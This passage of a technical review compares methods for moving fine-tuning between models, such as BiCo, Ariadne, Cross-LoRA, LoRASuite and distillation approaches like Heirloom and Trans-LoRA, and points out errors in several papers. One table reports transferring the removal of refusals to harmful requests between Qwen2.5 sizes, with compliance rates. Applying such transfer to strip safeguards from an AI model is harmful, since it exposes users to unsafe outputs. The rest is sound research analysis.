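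BiCo recovered 57%, 54% and 47% of the available gain. (In the last row, the paper gives the untouched model's average as 70.3%, but the eight scores behind it average 73.0%, so the gain is 10.2 points, not the reported 12.9.) Theseus does worse here than in its developers' tests, perhaps because Son and colleagues used fewer images in most cases and didn't search for a coefficient. Still, BiCo's lead is large, and it comes from combining the two kinds of alignment. Aligning only the inputs left the same-width recipient at 61.2%, and aligning only the gradients brought it to 70.5%.

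Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the wider recipient, BiCo recovered 84% of the gain on handwritten digits, which have ten classes, but only 12% on 196 models of car and 8% on 397 kinds of scene. A hundred images can't include every kind of scene, but even with five images per class, recovery on scenes rose only to 25%. The method seems to transfer broad distinctions much better than fine ones.

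Accuracy also depends on how representative the calibration images are. Average accuracy on the wider recipient was 66.0% when all 100 images came from one class, compared with 76.5% for a random sample.

Anyone with labelled examples could fine-tune on them instead. Son and colleagues compared BiCo with fine-tuning using five examples per class, and BiCo scored 78.5% against 67.2%. But they limited fine-tuning to one training step to match BiCo's compute. In practice, people would train for more steps, and the paper doesn't show how BiCo compares then.

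BiCo's advantage is smaller on T5. With 200 examples, it raised T5-Large's average on five sentence-pair tests from 71.1% to 76.1%, compared with 74.8% for Theseus and 86.8% for full fine-tuning.

### The same methods on Qwen models

Most of this evidence concerns images. The language tests mainly involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences into one of two or three categories, and T5 is an old design. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Modena group, tried Theseus and BiCo on the newer Qwen2.5 models. It transferred three kinds of training between model sizes: instruction following, maths, and the removal of refusals to harmful requests.

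They also introduced Ariadne, a method that transfers changes in activations instead of the weight difference. It records how fine-tuning changed the activations after each donor block and rotates that change into the recipient's coordinates with a Procrustes map. It then uses regression to calculate an update that produces about the same change when applied to one matrix in the matching recipient block.

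All figures in the table are percentages. For refusal removal, they show how often the model complied. The last column gives results for a model of the recipient's size that received that kind of training directly.

| Training moved | Untouched recipient | Theseus | BiCo | Ariadne | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B to 1.5B | 25.4 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Instructions, 1.5B to 0.5B | 19.5 | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 |
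| Maths, 1.5B to 3B | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 75.1 | not given |
| Maths, 1.5B to 0.5B | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 34.2 | not given |
| Refusal removal, 0.5B to 1.5B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 35.0 | 67.9 | 93.3 |
| Refusal removal, 1.5B to 0.5B | 54.2 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 67.5 | 99.6 |

BiCo clearly beat Theseus on images, but its lead mostly disappeared on instruction following and maths. Both methods transferred about a third to three fifths of the instruction-following gain, and neither transferred a useful amount of maths ability. Ariadne almost matched direct training on instruction following but added only about one point on maths. The small recipient's limited capacity, which Rinaldi and colleagues blame for its weak maths result, can't be the full explanation, because the 3-billion-weight recipient gained hardly more. That larger model's score before the transfer was already close to the fine-tuned donor's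 76.3%, so it may have had little to gain.

Theseus and BiCo also took longer than Ariadne to construct an update for the larger recipients, at about two and a half hours each compared with 22 minutes.

Other work on language models has transferred the weights themselves instead of a fine-tuning difference. Cui, Yang and colleagues (*Transport and Merge*, 2026) matched neurons between models with different architectures by correlating their activations, and blended a large model's weights into a smaller one. They report gains in low-resource languages and specialist subjects.

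### What agent skill would require

The instruction-following result is the most encouraging for agents, since an agent has to follow instructions too. But a habit such as answering in the requested form, like telling digits apart, may need only a broad shift in activations. Tool calls need exact syntax, and the edits to Qwen3 coding agents sometimes broke it even though both models had the same base. An approximate rotation would have to be very accurate for the inputs just before a tool call.

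The calibration data would also have to resemble the agent's work. Recordings of the old agent could supply examples of commands, file contents and error messages. A sample with only successful sessions would provide little information about failed commands, where agentic reinforcement learning seems to help most. BiCo also needs a loss to compute gradients from. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the simplest choice would be the loss for imitating those recordings, but its gradients may not align with those that produced the weight difference.

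Even perfect alignment would help only if the same training affected both models similarly. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) measured this in six families of image-text models by recording how fine-tuning changed each model's matching of images to captions. These changes can be compared without aligning any weights. Their average cosine similarity was 0.47 for the same task in different models, compared with 0.23 for different tasks in the same model. So the models share about half of what they learn from a task, and the rest is specific to each model.

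Finally, these methods calculate their maps from the base models' activations, one layer at a time. Once the update is applied, every layer receives slightly different inputs from the ones used for the calculation. This mismatch occurs once per image in a classifier but at every step in an agent, where a small error can lead to situations that neither the calibration data nor the original training covered.

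Qwen2.5 would allow a direct test, because it comes in several sizes and researchers have already used reinforcement learning to train tool-using and coding agents from the 7-billion-weight version. Someone could use BiCo or Ariadne to transfer the weight difference from one of these agents to another size of Qwen2.5, then compare the result on long tasks with the unmodified recipient and a copy of the recipient trained directly.

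## Converting low-rank adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

To use an agent adapter such as BTL-3 in a Llama or Gemma model, someone would first have to convert it. Theseus, BiCo and Ariadne all need example inputs for this. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) claims to convert adapters between model families in minutes, using only the weights. In the paper's tests, the converted adapters raised scores by about half a percentage point on average, and most of that gain came from two of the sixteen comparisons.

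### LoRA-X and singular directions

Cross-LoRA extends a method for image generators. Both rely on singular value decomposition, which Theseus applies to activations. Here it splits a weight matrix:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions in its output. Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of each pair of directions. For each pair, the layer measures how much of the input lies along the input direction, multiplies that amount by the strength, and scales the output direction by the result. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled directions. A truncated decomposition keeps only the r strongest pairs.

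Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, used this to design an adapter that they could move later. They froze the 320 strongest pairs of each base matrix and trained only a change to each strength:

ΔW = U ΔΣ Vᵀ

where ΔΣ is a diagonal matrix with 320 entries. An adapter of this kind can turn the model's existing features up or down but can't add new ones. To move it, the researchers project it onto the recipient's own directions, and they use it only in layers where the two models' directions are similar enough.

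The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a smaller model distilled from it, with adapters for a blue-fire drawing style. HPSv2 is an automatic score for image quality and fit to the prompt.

| Adapter | Trained on the recipient | Moved from the donor |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-X, rank 320 | 0.296 | 0.307 |
| Ordinary, rank 32 | 0.315 | 0.247 |
| Ordinary, rank 16 | 0.265 | 0.241 |

The constrained adapter lost no performance in the transfer, while the ordinary ones got clearly worse. Farhadzadeh and colleagues give no score for the recipient without an adapter, so it's unclear how much of the 0.307 came from the adapter. When they skipped the projection and copied the 320 changes directly to the recipient's own pairs, matching them in order of strength, the score fell to 0.124.

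*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, drops the training constraint. For a painting style transferred from Stable Diffusion XL to a distilled version of it, the new method scored 0.307, compared with 0.276 for the older projection and 0.304 for direct training. These transfers were all between closely related models. Farhadzadeh and colleagues estimated that transfer between the two Stable Diffusion families would be harder, and left transfer between architecture families as an open challenge.

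### How Cross-LoRA converts an adapter

Xia and colleagues took up that challenge for language models and ordinary adapters. For each matrix that the adapter changes, their procedure is:

1. Find the matrix with the same name in both base models, such as the query projection in layer 5. If either model lacks it, skip it.
2. Compute the 320 strongest pairs of directions for the donor's matrix, U(A) and V(A), and for the recipient's, U(B) and V(B).
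3. Use least squares to find the matrix P that brings the donor's output directions closest to the recipient's, by minimising ‖P U(A) − U(B)‖². Do the same for the input directions.
4. Take the aligned directions Ũ = P U(A), and Ṽ for the inputs, and project the adapter: ΔW(B) = Ũ (Ũᵀ ΔW(A) Ṽ) Ṽᵀ.

P is meant to handle unequal dimensions, since it has one row per recipient dimension and one column per donor dimension. But the printed formula in step 4 multiplies Ũ, which has the recipient's dimensions, by an adapter with the donor's, and that works only if the two are equal. The four models in the experiments have widths of 3,072, 2,304, 2,048 and 1,536, so the formula doesn't work for any pair of them. The obvious repair is to describe the adapter in the donor's own directions and rebuild it in the aligned ones:

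ΔW(B) = Ũ (U(A)ᵀ ΔW(A) V(A)) Ṽᵀ

A deeper problem is that the alignment in step 3 always succeeds, even if the recipient has random weights. The donor's directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so U(A)ᵀU(A) is the identity matrix, and P = U(B)U(A)ᵀ gives P U(A) = U(B) exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the models resemble each other, and the "aligned" directions are the recipient's own, in order of strength.

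The repaired formula moves whatever the adapter does along the donor's fifth-strongest direction, for example, to the recipient's fifth-strongest direction. Suppose a donor layer responds most strongly to French text and second most strongly to code, while the recipient layer does the reverse. An adapter that strengthens the donor's response to code would then strengthen the recipient's response to French. Singular directions also have arbitrary signs, so the sign can flip on a part of the adapter that links the second input direction to the first output direction. For a LoRA-X adapter, this matching by strength is exactly the copying that ruined the images. Xia and colleagues' code may do something better than their equations, but the paper doesn't explain what.

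They justify keeping 320 pairs by estimating that these hold at least 99% of the squared size of the weights. The estimate assumes a rate of decline in the singular values that they didn't measure in their four models. It also covers only the base weights, while an adapter may act mostly along weaker directions. Farhadzadeh and colleagues cite the original LoRA work's finding that adapters amplify features the base model had learned but not emphasised.

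Matching layers by name handles unequal depth crudely. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers and Llama 3.2 3B has 28, so converting an adapter from Qwen to Llama drops its last eight layers. In the other direction, Qwen's last eight layers get no update. BiCo at least pairs layers at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compares activations across 42 ordered pairs of models. It finds that corresponding layers broadly follow the same order, but that the match usually involves several layers at once.

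### Scores after conversion

Xia and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained rank-16 adapters for four multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA cover school science, and in HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The table shows accuracy in percent on the two tests where training made the most difference.

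| Recipient and test | No adapter | Converted adapter | Adapter trained on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Gemma, ARC-Challenge | 71.4 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 3B, ARC-Challenge | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama, HellaSwag | 56.6 | 56.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma, HellaSwag | 52.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3B, HellaSwag | 60.4 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
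| Qwen 1.5B, HellaSwag | 49.8 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

Across the sixteen comparisons, conversion raised scores by an average of 0.5 points and direct training by 0.8. The paper reports relative gains of 0.848% and 0.976%, but the results in its table average 0.67% and 1.32%. The ARC-Challenge results for Llama and Gemma account for almost four fifths of the total gain from conversion. On OpenBookQA, three of the four converted adapters did not change the score.

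HellaSwag is the most informative test because direct training produced its largest gains there, raising Llama's score by 4.4 points and the smaller Qwen's by 2.0. The converted adapters transferred almost none of this improvement, raising each model's score by less than 0.2 points.

Xia and colleagues say that the converted adapters perform comparably to directly trained ones. This is a weak comparison, because the directly trained adapters lowered the score in three of the sixteen cases. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used rank-8 adapters to raise average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.5% across 17 tasks and 18 models, including these four. The two studies used different tasks and training settings, but the gap in results suggests that Xia and colleagues' baseline was undertrained.

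The choice of donor model mattered, but the results don't fit the researchers' claim that conversion works best between models with the same type of attention and activation function. The largest average gain they mention, 2.63%, came from moving adapters from Gemma to Llama, which they describe as mismatched. Moving adapters from Qwen2.5 3B to Llama lowered scores by 0.20%, even though those models share both features.

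The conversion takes little time or memory. It took 349 seconds and 5.5 GB of memory on a V100 graphics card, and 564 seconds and 2.3 GB on an RTX 4090. Anyone with a downloaded adapter could convert it and test the result in an evening.

### How much could be formatting

Formatting could explain some or all of the gain of two to four points on ARC-Challenge, because the paper doesn't report how many answers were unreadable. The recipient models already answered 68% to 91% of the science questions correctly, so most of their answers must have been readable, but a gain this small requires only a few more readable answers in every hundred.

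Results from Gröger and colleagues make this more plausible. They replaced the adapter with one trained vector per layer, and added the same vector to that layer's activations for every input. This scored 74.6% on their 17 tasks, against 74.5% for the ordinary adapter. A constant vector can't store the answers to different science questions, so the base model must have had most of the necessary ability already. A converted adapter might raise a score in the same way, for example by making the model more likely to commit to one of the four options on every question. The conversion would then need to get only one direction per layer roughly right.

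As a control, Xia and colleagues converted adapters from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama by crudely resizing the matrices, without alignment. On ARC-Easy, this scored 83.2%, compared with 83.3% for Cross-LoRA and 82.6% for plain Llama. On ARC-Challenge, resizing scored 68.2%, slightly below plain Llama, while Cross-LoRA scored 70.7%. So the projection gave a benefit that resizing didn't, at least on one test for one pair of models.

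Llama's two-point gain doesn't show that the projection carried over knowledge of science. The researchers could have tested this by converting an adapter trained on an unrelated task with the same answer format, or by adding a random change of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues did, but they report neither test. If an adapter trained to sort film reviews into four lettered categories had also raised Llama's score by two points, the answer format would be the likely explanation.

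### GRAFT: a converted adapter as a starting point

A converted adapter that does little by itself might still save some training. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, tested this with adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they moved to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a related model that also processes images. For each new task, they did the following:

1. Pick the adapter whose description best matches the task from a library of 28 public ones.
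2. Run the same 461 text passages through both models, and use regression to find a matrix T that turns the recipient's layer inputs into the donor's.
3. Place T in front of the adapter and train the adapter on up to 3,000 examples of the new task, leaving T fixed.
4. Multiply T into the adapter's matrix A, which gives an ordinary adapter for the recipient.

T depends only on the two models, so the second step is needed only once. Like Theseus, the method aligns activations, but it aligns only the inputs and allows stretching as well as rotation.

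On ten text classification tasks, GRAFT averaged 83.3%, and training a fresh adapter for the same eight passes over the data averaged 82.2%. The unrounded gain is 1.17 points. One task, judging whether a passage answers a question about someone's motives, gained 4.6 points. Without it, the average gain is 0.8. (Dinh and colleagues also report a gain of 2.13 points on image tasks, but those adapters already came from the recipient model.)

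The individual results are noisy. The researchers ran the tasks in four orders, which should have made little difference because no run started from an adapter learned on an earlier task. But the gain on one review-rating task ranged from −3.0 to +5.0 points. The average gain was positive in all four orders, at 0.8 to 1.7 points, so there is probably a small real benefit.

The old adapters' advantage over the fresh ones may not come from the old skill. The fresh adapters all had rank 16, while the public ones ranged from rank 8 to 128 and covered different sets of matrices, so some had more capacity. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge this. They also give no results for the old adapters without T, so it's unclear whether the alignment helped. GRAFT also needs task data, as ReLoRA's retraining does.

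### Moving a skill between families

The evidence here on moving adapter weights between model families without training is limited to four multiple-choice tests on models of about 3 billion weights or fewer. None of the tests required a tool call or more than one step. In the *Heirloom* experiments, an adapter converted with LoRASuite, a related method, scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% with no adapter.

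The closest test on multi-step tasks transferred a written guide instead of weights. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The adapter raised the share of games won from 25% to 81%. An agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 then tried the model with and without the adapter, looked at where the two versions acted differently, and wrote a guide of at most about 800 words. With this guide in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B won 55% of games, up from 5%, and Qwen3.5-4B won 66%, up from 2%.

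These gains are far larger than any from converted weights, but the adapter explains little of them. Both recipients had lost mostly by typing invalid commands, which any guide would help to fix. When Swadha and colleagues gave the agent an adapter for a different task, its guides still raised Qwen2.5-7B to 52%, compared with 58% for guides based on the right adapter. A capable model can evidently work out how to play a household game without an adapter. When the agent could revise its guide after seeing the success rate, guides written without any adapter worked about as well on Llama as those written with one (41% against 45%), and better on Qwen3.5-4B.

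The adapter mattered when it encoded a behavior that nobody could guess. Swadha and colleagues trained two more adapters to insert a pointless step into each game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's guides contained the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions, although Qwen2.5-7B rarely followed it when given only the text. An adapter like that would be a good test of Cross-LoRA, because if a converted copy made Llama check its inventory before winning, better formatting couldn't explain it.

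## Teaching a new model generation from the old one when weights cannot be moved

An old adapter may not load on a new model generation, but the old model still runs with it and can teach the new model by distillation. *Heirloom*, from November 2026, compares distillation with reusing the adapter's weights across three generation changes and one refresh. In a film-tagging test, distillation lost at most 0.8 points of accuracy. A copied adapter lost 7.2 points on the refresh, and a converted one failed completely on a generation change.

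### Why a Qwen3 adapter doesn't fit Qwen3.5

According to the researchers, the three generation changes altered the models as follows (vocabulary sizes are rounded):

| Generation change | Number of layers | New layers using linear attention | Tokens in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | from 28 to 24 | 18 of 24 | from 152,000 to 248,000 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | from 36 to 32 | 24 of 32 | from 152,000 to 248,000 |
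| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 32 in both | none | from 32,000 to 200,000 |

Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Alibaba removed four layers and replaced three quarters of the attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The linear attention layers don't have the same query, key and value matrices, so an adapter's changes to the old matrices can't be applied to them. The tokens also have new ID numbers. Some feed-forward matrices keep their shape, but they probably receive different inputs because the network around them has changed.

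Microsoft changed less between the two Phi models. The number of layers and the width stayed the same, but the vocabulary grew sixfold and the attention heads are arranged differently, so only some of the old adapter's matrices fit the new model.

The fourth update, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, is a refresh. The old adapter loads without any conversion.

### Copied and converted adapters

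Each adapter in these tests learns how one of 19 people tags films. The model reads a film description and picks one of 15 tags, and its answer is correct if that person chose the same tag. The researchers first trained a general adapter on films that other people had tagged, standing in for one that a phone maker might supply. They then fine-tuned it on three quarters of the films that person had tagged, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with four different splits.

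On the refreshed model, the copied adapter scored 51.6%, compared with 58.9% on the old model. It did worse for 18 of the 19 people and got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. It still kept about half the benefit of personal training, since the new model scored 44.5% with only the general adapter and 58.3% after retraining on each person's own tags. Retraining also got 17% of the previously correct answers wrong, so some of the changed answers would have come with any update.

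Xu and colleagues found that an old adapter was a good starting point for retraining, and Lin and colleagues found the same for full weight differences. But here, starting from the copied adapter instead of the general adapter lowered the final score by 1.0 point with retraining and by 5.1 points with distillation. The general adapter already suited the new model and the task, so the old adapter was being compared with a stronger starting point than a blank adapter.

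For generation changes, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASuite*, proposed a conversion in five steps:

1. Match each layer of the old model with one in the new model.
2. Use the tokens that both vocabularies contain to estimate a matrix that translates the old model's internal features into the new model's.
3. Pair the attention heads whose weights are most alike after this translation.
4. Convert each head's adapter change using the translation and both models' weights.
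5. Fine-tune the result briefly on task data.

LoRASuite's released code doesn't support the Phi models, so *Heirloom* reimplemented the method from the published equations. Before fine-tuning, the converted adapter scored 8.9% on Phi-4-mini, while the model without any adapter scored 26.3%. Fine-tuning on up to 100 of the person's tagged films brought the converted adapter to only 26.2%, a blank adapter to 47.6%, and the general adapter to 57.7%.

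The fourth step seems to be wrong. Its formula multiplies by transposed weight matrices, but undoing a multiplication requires inverses. Suppose a model has a single weight of 3 and an adapter change of 0.1, and someone converts the adapter to the same model. The change should stay at 0.1, and with an inverse it does, because 0.1 × ⅓ × 3 = 0.1. Transposing a single number leaves it unchanged, so the formula gives 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 instead.

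When the researchers converted one person's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini back to the same model, it lost 25.8 points. When they used inverses and left the feed-forward features untranslated, only one prediction changed. On the real upgrade, the published formula enlarged the first layer's query, key and value changes by a factor of 610 on average. The 8.9% result is therefore mainly evidence against this formula, or against their reading of it. They don't report the corrected version's score on Phi-4-mini, which would be better evidence of whether matching heads and layers can work.

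*Heirloom* also notes that in Li and colleagues' own tests on Llama and Qwen, the converted adapter scored within a point of the new model with no adapter before fine-tuning. Cross-LoRA's average gain was about as small, at half a point. Copying only the matrices that fit Phi-4-mini added 0.3 points.

### Learning from the old model's probabilities

Distillation avoids matching the two models' insides. The researchers' method, also called Heirloom, works like this:

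1. Collect film descriptions as prompts.
2. Run the old model with the personal adapter on each one and save its probability for each of the 15 tags.
3. Unload the old model and load the new one with its general adapter.
4. Train that adapter until the new model gives similar probabilities.

Comparing next-token probabilities directly would fail, because the vocabularies differ. The method instead takes each model's raw score z for the first token of every tag and turns these into probabilities over the tags alone:

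p(tag) = exp(z(tag)) / [sum of exp(z) over all 15 tags]

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between old and new, averaged over the prompts:

loss = sum over tags of p(old) × log[p(old) / p(new)]

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the old model gives a film 60% for "dark comedy" and 40% for "violence", and the new one gives 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Training on the top answer alone would push the new model towards 100% for "dark comedy" and lose the information that this person might well have said "violence". Using all the probabilities raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points across the three generation changes.

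The prompts can come from three sources. The phone may have stored up to 128 of the person's film descriptions without the tags, the phone maker can supply 512 public descriptions, or the new model can generate 512 itself. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
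| New model, general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| Old adapter, copied or converted | – | – | 8.9 | 51.6 |
| Distillation, stored descriptions | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Distillation, public descriptions | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | not given |
| Distillation, descriptions by new model | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Retraining on the person's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 58.3 |

Distillation is easier with the stored descriptions because the old adapter trained on those same films. Its predictions largely reproduce the person's tags, so the new model gets most of the original labels back. The public and self-written descriptions are a harder test, but distillation with them still stayed within 2.2 points of the old model on every generation change.

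A control experiment shows that the personal adapter matters. When the teacher was the old model with only its general adapter, the new model scored 43% to 44% on the three generation changes, 11 to 15 points below the old model with its personal adapter. Better formatting or extra practice therefore can't explain the results, though they might explain Cross-LoRA's.

Distillation copies the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers. On two of the three generation changes, distillation lost fewer of the old model's correct answers than retraining did (14% against 21% on the smaller Qwen), but retraining corrected more of the old errors.

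Results were weaker when the model had to write text. In a second task, it wrote news headlines in one person's style. The researchers scored their overlap with the person's own headlines from 0 to 100. The new model couldn't match 15 probabilities in this task, so it trained on headlines the old model wrote. On the larger Qwen upgrade, distillation scored 13.6, compared with 13.4 for the old model and 14.6 for retraining on the real headlines. On the smaller upgrade, distillation scored 12.3, slightly below the old model's 12.7, and retraining scored 13.1. Adding the probabilities of individual tokens to the training made no clear difference.

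The whole procedure can run on a phone. On a OnePlus 15, moving the 4-billion-weight model's adapter by distillation with the stored descriptions took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. Retraining on tagged films took 10 minutes and used about 5%, mainly because it needed two passes over the data instead of eight. With public or self-written descriptions, distillation took over two hours and used an estimated 60% to 69% of a charge. Only one model has to be in memory at a time, since the saved probabilities for 128 films take up less than 4 KB.

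### Trans-LoRA and invented prompts

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of distilling an adapter with invented prompts. For companies that can't keep their customers' training data, the method stores just five example tasks per adapter, which the customer can clear of private information. It also stores a small second adapter, called a discriminator, which was trained while the real data was still available to tell real training prompts from invented ones.

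The new model generates many more prompts like the five examples. The discriminator discards those it classifies as synthetic. The old model, with its adapter, answers the rest, and a new adapter is trained on the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Transfer and test | Old model + adapter | New model, no adapter | New model, distilled adapter |
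|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to 13B, BIG-Bench Hard | 43.3 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 2B to 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 31.8 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B to Gemma 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 43.3 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 2B to 7B, GSM8K | 14.9 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| Llama 2 7B to Gemma 7B, MBPP | 27.2 | 37.9 | 48.7 |

Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the distilled adapter beats both the old model and the new model without an adapter. That standard is easy to meet when the new model is already much better, and their main results don't include an adapter trained on the new model with the real data.

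The last two rows are also hard to explain if the student learned the skill from the teacher. The teacher got only 15% of maths problems right, yet training on its mostly wrong answers improved a student that already got 41%. The Gemma models were base models without chat training, so a few hundred examples of the expected question and answer format may have helped even when the answers were wrong. The transfer from Llama 2 7B to 13B is more convincing because the researchers used chat models and the old adapter clearly outperformed the plain new model.

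On that pair they also varied the prompts. Wikipedia passages gave 37.3%, slightly below the score with no adapter. The five examples alone gave 39.8%, unfiltered invented prompts 42.0%, and filtered ones 43.4%. So prompts have to resemble the task, and an agent's teacher would need realistic jobs to work on. The filter may matter less elsewhere. When *Heirloom* adapted it to film tagging, the filter changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

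Wang and colleagues also moved an adapter twice, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B and then to Gemma 7B. It scored 45.0%, compared with 44.1% when moved directly from Llama 2 7B to Gemma 7B with the same discriminator. Someone maintaining an adapter over several releases could use each new model to teach the next, though they tested only two steps on one benchmark, and scores might still decline slowly over more. Each transfer took about ten hours on one GPU, far longer than adding a weight difference.

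### Moving the difference through a model's outputs

Two methods from 2026 apply the subtraction from the start of this subject to what models output. *Logit Grafting* works while the model writes. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method runs three models on the same text and combines their logits:

z(new) = z(large base) + α × [z(small, post-trained) − z(small base)]

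In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability for each token by a ratio raised to the power α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The ratio is the post-trained small model's probability for that token divided by the small base model's. Suppose the large base model gives token A 60% and token B 40%, the small base model gives each 50%, and the post-trained small model gives A 20% and B 80%. With α = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 for B, so the combined model chooses B with probability 0.64 / 0.88 ≈ 73%.

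Using a pair of 1.5-billion-weight models, the method closed 84% to 92% of the gap in maths scores between a 7-billion-weight base and its own fully post-trained version, which is a proper baseline for direct fine-tuning. The added difference changed only 4% to 13% of the tokens, mostly where the model had low confidence in its next token. A Qwen pair also raised Llama 3 8B's GSM8K accuracy by 15%, using a table to translate between the vocabularies. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues use similar arithmetic so that a small model guides a large one to reason at length.

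For a new release, the small pair could be the old agent and its base. The method changes no weights and needs no training, but all three models must process every token. If the old agent is as large as the new release, each step takes about three times as much compute, which adds up over a long task. The reported tests cover maths, truthfulness and preferences between answers, so it is unknown whether tool calls would keep their exact syntax.

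Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, turn the difference into training text. Their method, CoDIT, has the teacher pick each token v by the score

s(v) = log P(v, post-trained) − log P(v, base)

which favours tokens that post-training made more likely. Without a limit, the teacher would pick absurd tokens that the base almost never writes, so it may choose only among those the post-trained model considers reasonably likely. A student of any architecture can then train on the finished answers.

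The score is closely related to the weight difference Δ. For a small Δ,

s(v) ≈ Δ · (gradient of log P(v) at the base model)

This is the same first-order approximation that helps explain transfer between OLMo checkpoints. The teacher picks the token whose probability grows fastest when the weights move along Δ. To test the connection, Ichinose and colleagues trained Olmo 3's base model on text from its own post-trained version and compared the resulting weight change with the one from the actual post-training. The cosine similarity was 0.149 with CoDIT and 0.132 with ordinary answers. Training on CoDIT text evidently moves the weights in a direction slightly closer to the original, but both similarities are low, so the student may learn similar behaviour through quite different weight changes.

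In the main tests, three teachers from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families answered about 250,000 requests, and three students trained on the answers. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, students trained on CoDIT answers beat those trained on ordinary answers for all nine teacher-student pairs, by 3.6 points on average. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, they did better for only five of the nine pairs. Ichinose and colleagues leave reasoning and multi-turn conversation, both of which agents need, to future work.

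### From single answers to whole agent runs

When an agent trained on a teacher's recorded runs makes a wrong tool call, it can end up in a situation that none of those runs contain, where another mistake is more likely. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) identifies these compounding errors as a main weakness of this kind of training. They don't arise in a task like film tagging, where the answer for one film has no effect on the next.

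The paper's method brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct close to a 72-billion-parameter teacher in tool use across 12 benchmarks, and clearly beat both plain imitation and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Robotics researchers have long had a remedy called DAgger, in which the student acts and the teacher provides the actions it would have taken in the situations the student reaches. The paper describes DAgger in its original form as unsuited to language agents, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) cites later work that revisits DAgger for such agents.

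Corrections like these require working tools, whereas Heirloom needed only a list of film descriptions. *SteerDistill* (2026), a method for compressing agents, has a teacher revise the student's mistakes. The software must restore the files, accounts and conversation to their state just before the mistake, and reliably check whether the revised step is right. The method also needs a run in which the teacher succeeded.

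The amount of data can also be much larger. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes 5 million recorded runs by a DeepSeek teacher in environments that imitate websites and desktop computers. For every correct tool call, its developers generated three wrong ones: one with the wrong data type, one with an invented parameter, and one that is valid but makes no sense, such as a flight date in the past. They also trained the model to write a corrected answer after seeing a failed one and a critique of it:

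loss = −sum of log P(corrected answer | task, failed answer, critique)

This addresses recovery from errors directly, which is where Zhu, Jin and colleagues found the largest benefit of agentic reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests that the ability to recover from errors survives distillation. In one example from *SteerDistill*, the student tries to write to a file that doesn't exist, creates the file and tries again. In another, it removes an argument that the messaging tool doesn't accept, finds that it has to log in, does so and sends the message. The teacher gave no help during these runs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the student recovers.

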